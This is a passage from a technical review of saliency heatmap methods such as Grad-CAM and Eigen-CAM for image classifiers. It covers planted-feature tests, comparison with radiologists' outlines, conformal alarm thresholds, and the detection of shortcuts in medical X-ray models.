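In the Simon Fraser University thesis *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rattenberry (2022) applied the procedure to chest X-rays and included Eigen-CAM. Rattenberry added a watermark of random size and position to the positive images and measured its overlap with the hottest part of each map as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The table gives the average IoU over ten cut-offs for "hottest", from 50% to 95% of the maximum possible value, with ten images per run. Full-Grad combines gradients from all layers.

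| Network and run | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM | Full-Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, first run | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-34, second run | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-34, third run | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| VGG-16, 100% accuracy | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16, 55% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

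All three ResNet-34 networks had an accuracy above 97%, so they must have used the watermark. But in the third run, most of the maps highlighted the border between the spine and the lung. An engineer who trusted them would have concluded that the network relied on anatomy. Grad-CAM's maps for the accurate VGG-16 were blank because the weighted sum of feature maps was not positive anywhere. Averaging the gradients may have caused this, and a HiResCAM map would have been a useful check.

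Eigen-CAM scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM in the first two runs, but ten images per run is weak evidence. The scores are also doubtful because a watermark is conspicuous and may dominate the feature maps whether or not the decision depends on it. In the last row, Full-Grad's heat overlapped with the watermark even though the network had 55% accuracy, which is barely better than guessing, and so can't have relied much on the watermark. Rattenberry counts this overlap in Full-Grad's favour, but for finding faults it is closer to a false alarm.

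A decoy, meaning a second feature unrelated to the label, would expose the problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding one, such as a white border, to randomly chosen images. The decoy doesn't help an accurate network classify the images, so the heat on it should fall towards zero. Eigen-CAM can pass this version of the test only if the network has stopped responding to the decoy by the target layer.

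Planted features are more distinct than the faults an engineer hopes to find, and the network trained on them is not the one in use. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend the procedure as a "dry run" of the planned method before analysing the real model. Failure is a strong warning about the method, but finding a planted watermark is weaker evidence that it can find faint or scattered clues.

Tjoa and Guan avoid training on altered photographs by generating pictures of simple cells, along with a map of the parts that distinguish each class. But their maps mark what a person would consider distinctive. A network might recognise a cell with eight tails from only some of them, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower for leaving out the rest.

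### Agreement with experts

The same difficulty is much greater when experts provide the reference answers. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison of this kind for chest X-rays in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They trained groups of 30 networks to detect ten findings, such as a collapsed lung or a pacemaker, and tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three others outlined the same images independently, which showed how well radiologists agree.

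Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally came closest to the reference, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and was generally larger for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one image. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident.

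These numbers measure the network and the heatmap together. A low score can mean that the heatmap missed the evidence the network used, or that the network used evidence outside the outline and the heatmap showed it correctly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. For example, the network detected medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the hottest point lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. A network might recognise a device from a short piece of tube or from something that usually accompanies it, and in either case a faithful heatmap need not cover the whole outline.

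Gradient averaging causes no error at the last layer of DenseNet-121, so it can't explain the poor overlap if Saporta and colleagues used that layer, as is usual. The remaining possible explanations are then the coarse grid, cells responding to parts of the image outside their own squares, and the network actually using other evidence.

A high score for agreement with experts is also ambiguous. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how a heatmap may mark the expected object while the network relies on something else, and how people then accept the map because it confirms their beliefs. Agreement is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the network used the region the experts outlined.

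Much of the medical work from 2026 still lacks that evidence. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines on 912 images and found an average IoU of 0.72, with the hottest point inside the lesion in 91% of cases. These results are far better than those for chest X-rays, but they still measure only agreement with radiologists. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected abnormality, though 9% showed heat that seemed to come from image artefacts. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review could not show what the maps look like when the network is wrong.

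The strongest recent studies compare outlines and also change the image. Jaheen did this with filled-in mammograms, and Poolpol and colleagues did it with deletion tests. Neither study tested Eigen-CAM this way, and the evidence on Eigen-CAM still comes mostly from photographs with one main object.

### Checks before using heatmaps for detection

An engineer should run these checks with the same layer, target and rescaling that the alarm will use and, wherever possible, on the network that the alarm will monitor.

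1. Compute maps for two classes on images that contain both. If the maps are identical, the alarm will miss faults in the decision layers.
2. Randomise the final layer several times, then deeper layers, and compare the unscaled maps with their signs kept. Look at some of the maps as well, since a single similarity measure can mislead.
3. Delete regions in order of heat on a few hundred normal images, using both a blurred and a plain fill. The method should clearly beat random order and the plain sum of the feature maps.
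4. Train a copy of the network with a planted mark and a decoy, both about the size of the faults the alarm should catch. Count how often the hottest point lies on each.
5. Cover the hottest region in a sample of suspicious maps and rerun the network, before blaming either the map or the model.
6. Use expert outlines only after these checks, and treat a mismatch as a case to investigate.

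## Turning heatmaps into an alarm

An alarm has to work without a person studying each heatmap. A program normalises the heatmap, reduces it to a number and compares that number with the values for a reference set of normal cases. If the number lies beyond a threshold, the program raises an alarm. An engineer or a second program then confirms the alarm by changing the image and rerunning the model.

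### From a map to a number

To normalise a map, the program divides every cell by the sum of all cells. The Grad-CAM map from the running example becomes

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; p=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The uncentred Eigen-CAM map gives the same result, but the HiResCAM map has all its heat in the top-left cell, so a reference set made with one method can't be used with another.

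The simplest number is the share of heat inside an object mask, the set of cells that cover the object. The tests with planted features use the same measure, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls relevance mass accuracy. If the object occupies the top-left cell, the share is 0.75. A large mask contains a large share of the heat even when the map is uniform. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, therefore divide the share by the fraction of the image that the mask covers. This gives 0.75/0.25 = 3 in the example, whereas a uniform map would score 1.

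The program can instead compare shapes by keeping only the heatmap cells above a cut-off and computing their overlap with the mask, measured as intersection over union. With a cut-off at half the maximum, only the top-left cell remains and the overlap is 1. At a quarter of the maximum, the bottom-right cell remains too and the overlap falls to 0.5, so the cut-off has to be the same for every image.

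Entropy measures how widely the heat spreads and needs no mask:

$$H=-\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}=0.75\times0.415+0.25\times2=0.81\text{ bits}.$$

For a map with four cells, entropy ranges from 0, when one cell has all the heat, to 2 bits, when all four have the same amount. On a 14 by 14 grid, the maximum is 7.6 bits. Entropy is sensitive to how a program rescales its maps. If a four-cell map has 3 in one cell and 2 in the others, subtracting the lowest value from every cell first lowers the entropy from 1.97 bits to 0.

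The last common number is the distance from a reference map $r$, usually the average of the normalised maps of normal cases. One version is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the share of heat that would have to move to turn one map into the other:

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}|p_{ij}-r_{ij}|.$$

Suppose the reference map has 0.6 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.2 below. The distance is then (0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.2.

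A score that divides by a map's heat is undefined when the map is blank. Chapagai and colleagues score blank maps as if they were uniform, but an alarm should probably count them separately. For example, Rattenberry's accurate VGG-16 produced blank Grad-CAM maps even though it relied on the planted watermark.

### What each number catches

Suppose the two hot cells in the example trade places, so that most of the heat is at the bottom right. The share on the object falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the distance from the reference map rises from 0.2 to 0.55, but the entropy stays at 0.81 bits. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that entropy and similar measures use only the values in a map, not their positions. They also found that different measures of this kind rank different maps as the most concentrated.

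| Number | Abnormality it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat in the mask | Heat on the background | A trigger or patch on the object; any fault if the object fills the image |
| Overlap after thresholding | Heat that misses the object or covers little of it | The same faults, and weak heat below the cut-off |
| Entropy | One small hot spot, or heat scattered over the image | Heat in the wrong place with a normal spread |
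| Distance from a reference map | Unusual position or spread, if the images are aligned | Faults that the reference cases share |

Measuring a heatmap's distance from an average reference map works well for chest X-rays or images from a fixed camera, where the same thing appears in the same place. In ordinary photographs, a dog may stand on the left or the right, so a good heatmap can be far from the reference.

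The normal spread of heat also depends on the images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) examined satellite and aerial pictures, in which one type of land can cover nearly the whole image. For a picture of a forest, a map that marked all the forest scored 0.08 on a measure of concentration, but it was easier to interpret than a map that marked one small area, which scored 0.47 and was misleading. An alarm triggered by scattered heat alone would therefore flag the first map instead of the second.

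A heatmap's entropy can be abnormally low, which may point to an adversarial patch, or abnormally high, which may point to a model with nothing to rely on. The alarm score should be the distance from the typical entropy of normal cases, so that both extremes score high.

### A threshold from normal cases alone

Engineers usually have plenty of normal images and few examples of the fault they fear. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a way to set the threshold without any abnormal cases. It requires a score that is higher for more unusual maps, such as 1 minus the share of heat on the object. With $n$ normal scores and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

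$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 normal scores and a target of 5%, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The program raises an alarm when a new score is higher than the 95th smallest.

If the new image is normal and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so it triggers an alarm 5% of the time, or possibly less often if some scores are tied.

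This guarantee requires no assumptions about the heatmaps, but it covers only false alarms. For example, a random score would also flag 5% of normal cases but would detect only 5% of faults.

The 5% is an average over all the reference sets the engineer might have collected. For any particular set of 99, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 999 cases, the typical difference is 0.7 points, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that with $n$ normal cases, the method cannot give a new case a p-value below $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% target needs at least 19 normal cases and a 1% target at least 99.

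Checking the threshold on further normal cases is easy. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026) does this for a network that searches radio recordings for signals from other civilisations. The threshold applied to the network's output score, but the procedure would be the same for a heatmap score. Imran set the threshold above 99% of 10,800 recordings without a signal, then tested it on 300 controls. Four controls exceeded it, a rate of 1.33%, which is consistent with the 1% target.

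### When the false-alarm rate drifts

The guarantee fails if new normal cases differ from the old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of collecting images in the morning and using the system in the afternoon, when the light is different. Heatmaps can also shift. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from one American hospital and used it at another. For five of the six findings they could compare, the Grad-CAM heat was less concentrated on the chest at the second hospital. A threshold set at the first hospital would probably have raised more false alarms at the second.

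Images from one source can also be less informative than the same number of independent images. For example, consecutive camera frames, like those a robot monitor such as OGAM checks, are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one run provide far less information than 1,000 independent cases.

A single threshold can hide large differences between classes. If maps for "fence" are normally more spread out than maps for "dog", most false alarms will come from fence images. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a separate threshold for each group. For heatmaps, the natural group is the predicted class, which the program knows at run time. Each class then needs its own set of normal cases.

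The images used to set the threshold must also be different from those used to train the model or compute the average reference map. An image that contributed to the average is slightly closer to it than a new one would be, so using it makes the threshold too low. If an engineer runs two alarms, each with a 5% false-alarm target, up to 10% of normal cases will trigger at least one.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that abnormal cases accidentally included in the reference set often push the false-alarm rate well below its target and make the detector miss more faults. Suppose 5 of the 99 reference cases are faulty and have the five highest scores. The alarm threshold, set at the 95th smallest score, then comes from a faulty case, and the alarm will miss every new fault that scores lower.

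### Why most alarms may be false

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are abnormal, an alarm that detects 90% of the abnormal images finds 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal images, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 50 false alarms. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, nearly two thirds of all alarms would be real, but the detection rate usually falls because a stricter threshold misses more faults. The stricter target also requires at least 199 normal cases.

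A slower second test, run only on the images that raised an alarm, can remove more of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, the original 585 alarms shrink to 81 real and about 50 false, and the engineer needs to run it on just 6% of the images.

### Heatmaps as a warning of wrong predictions

Many proposals use the alarm to predict that the model is wrong, as well as to flag unusual maps. *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tried this on photographs of skin lesions. It shows that a map for the predicted class alone can look reassuring even when the prediction is wrong, with an example whose heat lay squarely on the lesion. The program therefore computes a Grad-CAM map for every class and labels each pixel with the class whose map is strongest there.

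The program then uses the lesion's outline to calculate the fraction of the lesion and the fraction of the surrounding skin that the highlighted area covers. One of the two datasets came without outlines, so a separate network drew them, and any mistake it made would affect the alarm.

When both measures were within their normal range, MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, was right about 80% of the time, and a vision transformer was right about 70% on one dataset. Outside the range, accuracy fell to about 30%. The measures may therefore be useful as an alarm, but their correlations with accuracy varied greatly.

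| Network and dataset | Coverage of the lesion | Coverage of the surrounding skin |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ISIC 2017 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV2, ISIC 2019 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Vision transformer, ISIC 2017 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Vision transformer, ISIC 2019 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

The lowest value was −0.14, for the correlation between lesion coverage and the F1 score, another measure of performance. An alarm built on lesion coverage would therefore have been useless for the transformer on the second dataset. The 0.50 in the first row is also odd, because more heat on healthy skin went with better predictions. Perhaps the maps covered more of both the lesion and the healthy skin when the network was right.

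Paxton and colleagues also trained a second classifier to decide when to involve a human. On blurred photographs, it recognised most of the correct predictions and, in most settings, at least three quarters of the wrong ones. But its inputs included the network's probabilities as well as the two heatmap measures, so this result doesn't show how much the heatmaps contributed.

Chapagai and colleagues measured that contribution on 303,768 decisions for each of two networks. The X-rays came from the hospital that supplied the training data, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a network reported, they computed how strongly the Grad-CAM heat was concentrated on the chest. They then tested how well this number separated correct reports from false ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. They compared it with the network's confidence, defined as the distance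 between its score and its decision threshold.

For DenseNet-121, the heatmap number scored lower than confidence at all three sites: 0.484 versus 0.646 at the training hospital, 0.487 versus 0.607 at Stanford, and 0.618 versus 0.685 in Hanoi. When Chapagai and colleagues added the heatmap number to an error detector based on confidence, they could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

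In Hanoi, the addition made the DenseNet-121 detector worse by 0.023. At the training hospital, reports with more concentrated heat had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector had learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such reports were wrong less often. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of findings at each hospital, since within a single finding, heat concentration predicted errors at close to chance level at both.

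They also explain that the maps were so uninformative because a confident false report comes from strong evidence for the finding, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct report. Their mask covers the lungs, the heart and the space around them, so it can't separate a lesion from healthy lung. A tighter mask might work better, but nobody knows where to draw it for a new patient.

Smaller studies also suggest that this relation changes with the model. *Evidential Deep Learning with conditional entropy for glaucoma detection* (2026) found that a "focus index" of Grad-CAM maps clearly separated right from wrong predictions for networks trained with one method, but not for three common alternatives. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), heat tended to scatter or shift off the tumour when a model misread a brain scan. Those were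 the same cases in which the model's probabilities were uncertain, so the heatmap may have added nothing there either.

Anyone who wants to catch ordinary mistakes should therefore start with the model's confidence and add a heatmap score only if it helps on labelled cases from the setting where the model is used. Heatmaps are more promising when the model can be confident for a bad reason, such as a shortcut or a trigger.

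### Comparing a model with a reference model

An alarm can also apply to a whole model. In *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when someone runs a model on a kind of image it was not trained for. The task was to judge how far a joint at the base of the skull had fused, which helps orthodontists estimate a patient's growth. The unsuitable models were trained to classify jaw misalignment from X-rays of the head.

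They averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the most accurate suitable model, which was right in 80% of cases. For each test image, they compared the candidate model's map with this average using seven formulas, including overlap after thresholding, correlation and two distances between the maps' distributions of heat. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used the seven results to accept or reject the case.

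The forest correctly classified 87.5% of 586 cases, 274 suitable and 312 unsuitable, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.935. No single formula would have been enough to separate the two groups. For example, correlation with the reference map averaged 0.40 for suitable models and −0.02 for unsuitable ones, but some suitable cases scored as low as −0.77 and some unsuitable ones as high as 0.81.

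These were also gross mismatches, and the forest's training data included examples of them. A model with a subtle shortcut would be harder to reject, and the comparison would favour that model if the reference model had the same shortcut. A model with a different map also isn't necessarily worse, because two accurate models may use different evidence.

Halimi Milani and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They summed the responses of all filters in the first convolutional layer and compared the resulting grids using the same seven formulas. This raised accuracy to 99.4% and required no gradients or target class. The test is enough to find misapplied models because it detects a different training history. It does not detect attention to the wrong part of the image, since the first layer comes long before the decision.

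*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) builds two reference heatmaps for each class, one summarizing correctly classified images and the other summarizing attacked images that the model wrongly assigned to that class. A new input counts as an attack if its heatmap is more similar to the second reference. This can be more sensitive than a threshold set from normal cases, but only for attacks that resemble the collected ones.

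### Confirming an alarm

An alarm shows that a map is unusual. The engineer can test whether the highlighted region affected the output by covering or replacing it and rerunning the model. This is the first step of a deletion curve, applied to a single image.

The result needs a comparison, because covering any part of an image may change the output a little. A simple comparison is to cover 19 random regions of the same size and shape as the flagged one, one at a time. If the flagged region were no different from the others, covering it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

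The choice of filling also affects the result. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* describes a case where a model's certainty that a picture showed agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99 when a black rectangle covered part of the fields. Black rectangles are unlike real land, and the remaining fields were enough for the prediction. It is safer to try two fillings, such as a blur and a piece of ordinary background, and to trust the result only if they agree.

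Imran's study shows how much the size of the covered region can matter. Imran decided in advance that, in at least 9 of 12 recordings, erasing the three hottest regions should remove at least half of the rise in score caused by an added signal. It did so in only 3, 4 and 7 recordings for the three groups of detections. Erasing the six hottest regions removed between 68% and 85% of the rise on average, while erasing six random regions removed at most 12%. The heatmaps marked regions that mattered, but the evidence extended beyond the top three. Imran chose six regions after seeing the first result, so that finding needs a fresh test.

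If covering the hottest region doesn't change the output, the map may be wrong, or the model may have enough evidence elsewhere. Covering the next hottest regions as well can help distinguish these explanations.

A change in the output confirms that the region influenced the prediction, but not that the prediction is wrong. Imran compared false alarms caused by simulated interference from Earth with true detections that had similar scores. In both groups, the heat followed the added line, and erasing the hottest regions removed most of the rise in score. The network had responded to both kinds of line in the same way, and its heatmaps gave no way to distinguish the false alarms from the true detections.

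The engineer therefore still has to decide whether the region should have mattered. For snow behind a wolf, knowing the task is enough to decide. For a suspected trigger or patch, it helps to paste the region onto other images, as SentiNet does, as well as remove it from the original.

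## Looking for shortcuts learned from the training data

A model that relies on a shortcut can be accurate and confident on its test set if the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Engineers therefore use heatmaps to look for shortcuts that the test results don't reveal. A well-known example is a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses.

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but classified only 82% of new test images correctly. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

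The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on new images rose to 90%. In the example pictures, the retrained network's heatmaps highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves. The old network had also classified that nurse correctly, but its heatmap highlighted the face.

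The maps alone did not show that the network was using gender, since a face also gives clues to other things, such as age. The conclusion came from combining the maps with the mistakes and the counts. Sorting the mistakes by gender might have led to the same repair without any heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues don't report covering the faces and rerunning the network, which would have tested the maps directly. The case was easy for heatmaps because the cue was visible, in one place and part of a familiar stereotype.

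### Hospital X-rays

Disease rates differ between hospitals, so anything that identifies the hospital can become a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the New York and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

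Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They computed class activation maps for this network, not for the pneumonia detector. Some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to show left or right. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

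The best evidence that pneumonia detectors rely on which hospital an image came from is an experiment that changed the training data. When pneumonia was equally common in the training images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a detector scored 0.739 on new images from those two sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The detector had learned to use the hospital as a clue, which helped only where the hospital still predicted pneumonia.

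Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design and found that the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

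The researchers made their heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a pixel-level method that compares an image with a set of reference images. Some heat was in the lungs, but much of it was on left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To check whether the model relied on the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds more.

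These numbers come from a single pair of images, but the experiment directly tests what the heatmaps suggested. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that work there too. Patient positioning, for example, differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a disadvantage when the shortcut is a small marker. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared Grad-CAM with a pixel-level gradient method on correct COVID-19 predictions. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The pixel-level maps highlighted similar areas and also monitor wires, tubes and written annotations.

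A lack of heat on a marker is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* found heat outside the chest in only a few Grad-CAM maps and concluded from this that marks outside the lungs were not decisive. Covering the marks and rerunning the networks would have been a better test.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

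In these cases, the researchers could recognise the shortcut once they saw it, and often had reason to expect one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

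They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took images without the planted signal that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal and counted how many moved into that class. If $\hat y(x)$ is the prediction for image $x$, $x+s$ is the image with the signal added and $j$ is the chosen class, the score is

$$P\big(\hat y(x+s)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

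A network with a score above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

The heatmap methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using the structural similarity index, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

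- **Known-signal detection** compares the shortcut model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the two models' maps of an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because the shortcut model then looks normal.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to use the signal too.

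The table shows the results for bone age.

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
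| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag and the stripes fairly well when the image contained them. They did not mark the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. The normal models' maps also showed heat on the tag, so heat there did not prove that a model was using it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects but do not reveal an unknown one. To confirm a shortcut, they recommend using images that contain the suspected signal and computing the heatmap for the class that the signal predicts.

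The cause-for-concern results are weaker support for this conclusion than they may seem. Three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two models' maps differed. But none of the measures compares two normal models, whose maps might differ just as much, so an engineer could not tell whether the difference was meaningful.

This part of the test also assumes that the engineer sees only images without the signal. Real shortcuts are often present in the available images, like the faces in the doctor and nurse pictures. The engineer then has to notice the pattern and recognise it as a problem.

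### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives a heatmap and predicts whether the model it explains relies on a shortcut. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

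The idea comes from information theory. If half of the maps come from shortcut models, the lowest possible average loss of such a classifier, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{maps of shortcut models},\ \text{maps of normal models}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 when the two groups of maps have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because the loss was hard to estimate reliably.

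For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier was trained on the maps of 70 models of each kind and tested on the remaining 30 of each. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate for images that did not contain the signal and came from unrelated classes, even though those maps had no obvious sign that a person could use to tell the models apart.

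Cardozo and colleagues also tested the earlier study's similarity measures on artificial heatmaps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, nearly as high as the 1.000 for ideal maps, so such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The original results may not have this problem, since Adebayo and colleagues measured almost no similarity between two random images. The two teams probably scaled their maps differently.

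The two studies are compatible because the human readers did not know the shortcut, whereas the classifier had learned from 70 models that had it. Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether the classifier would recognise a different shortcut. It may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images, much as comparing first-layer responses can reveal a model's training history. The method is useful to someone with a single suspicious model only if they can train many similar models with and without the suspected shortcut.

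### People judging models from heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts.

Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has chosen. The table gives the median ratings.

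| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered the shortcut model's rating by one point compared with predictions alone, but only to the middle of the scale. Telling people about possible shortcuts did not lower it further. Only the group that knew about the shortcuts and had TCAV, which tests a named concept directly, gave a median rating that amounted to a rejection.

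Selvaraju and colleagues had obtained a more encouraging result with Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper version of the map. They showed 54 online workers explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both models had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

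This task was easier because the workers compared two models, and neither had a planted shortcut. They may also have preferred the clearer pictures, since guided backpropagation produces detailed images even from networks with random weights. In a separate test by Selvaraju and colleagues, 43 workers had to name the class that a picture explained. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation.

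Adebayo and colleagues cite other studies in which heatmaps gave people limited help. In one of these, a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

### Evidence on Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or Eigen-CAM, and only some of their findings are likely to carry over. No heatmap can mark a tag that is missing from the image, so the problem with unknown signals applies to both methods. The false-alarm results are less certain to apply to Grad-CAM, because pixel-level gradient maps often highlight sharp edges like those of a tag, while Grad-CAM works from later feature maps. Eigen-CAM does not use the decision layers, so it may produce more false alarms.

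Grad-CAM's smooth patches may be easier to read than SmoothGrad's scattered pixels. This could help people notice a shortcut, or make them too confident in a map that looks right.

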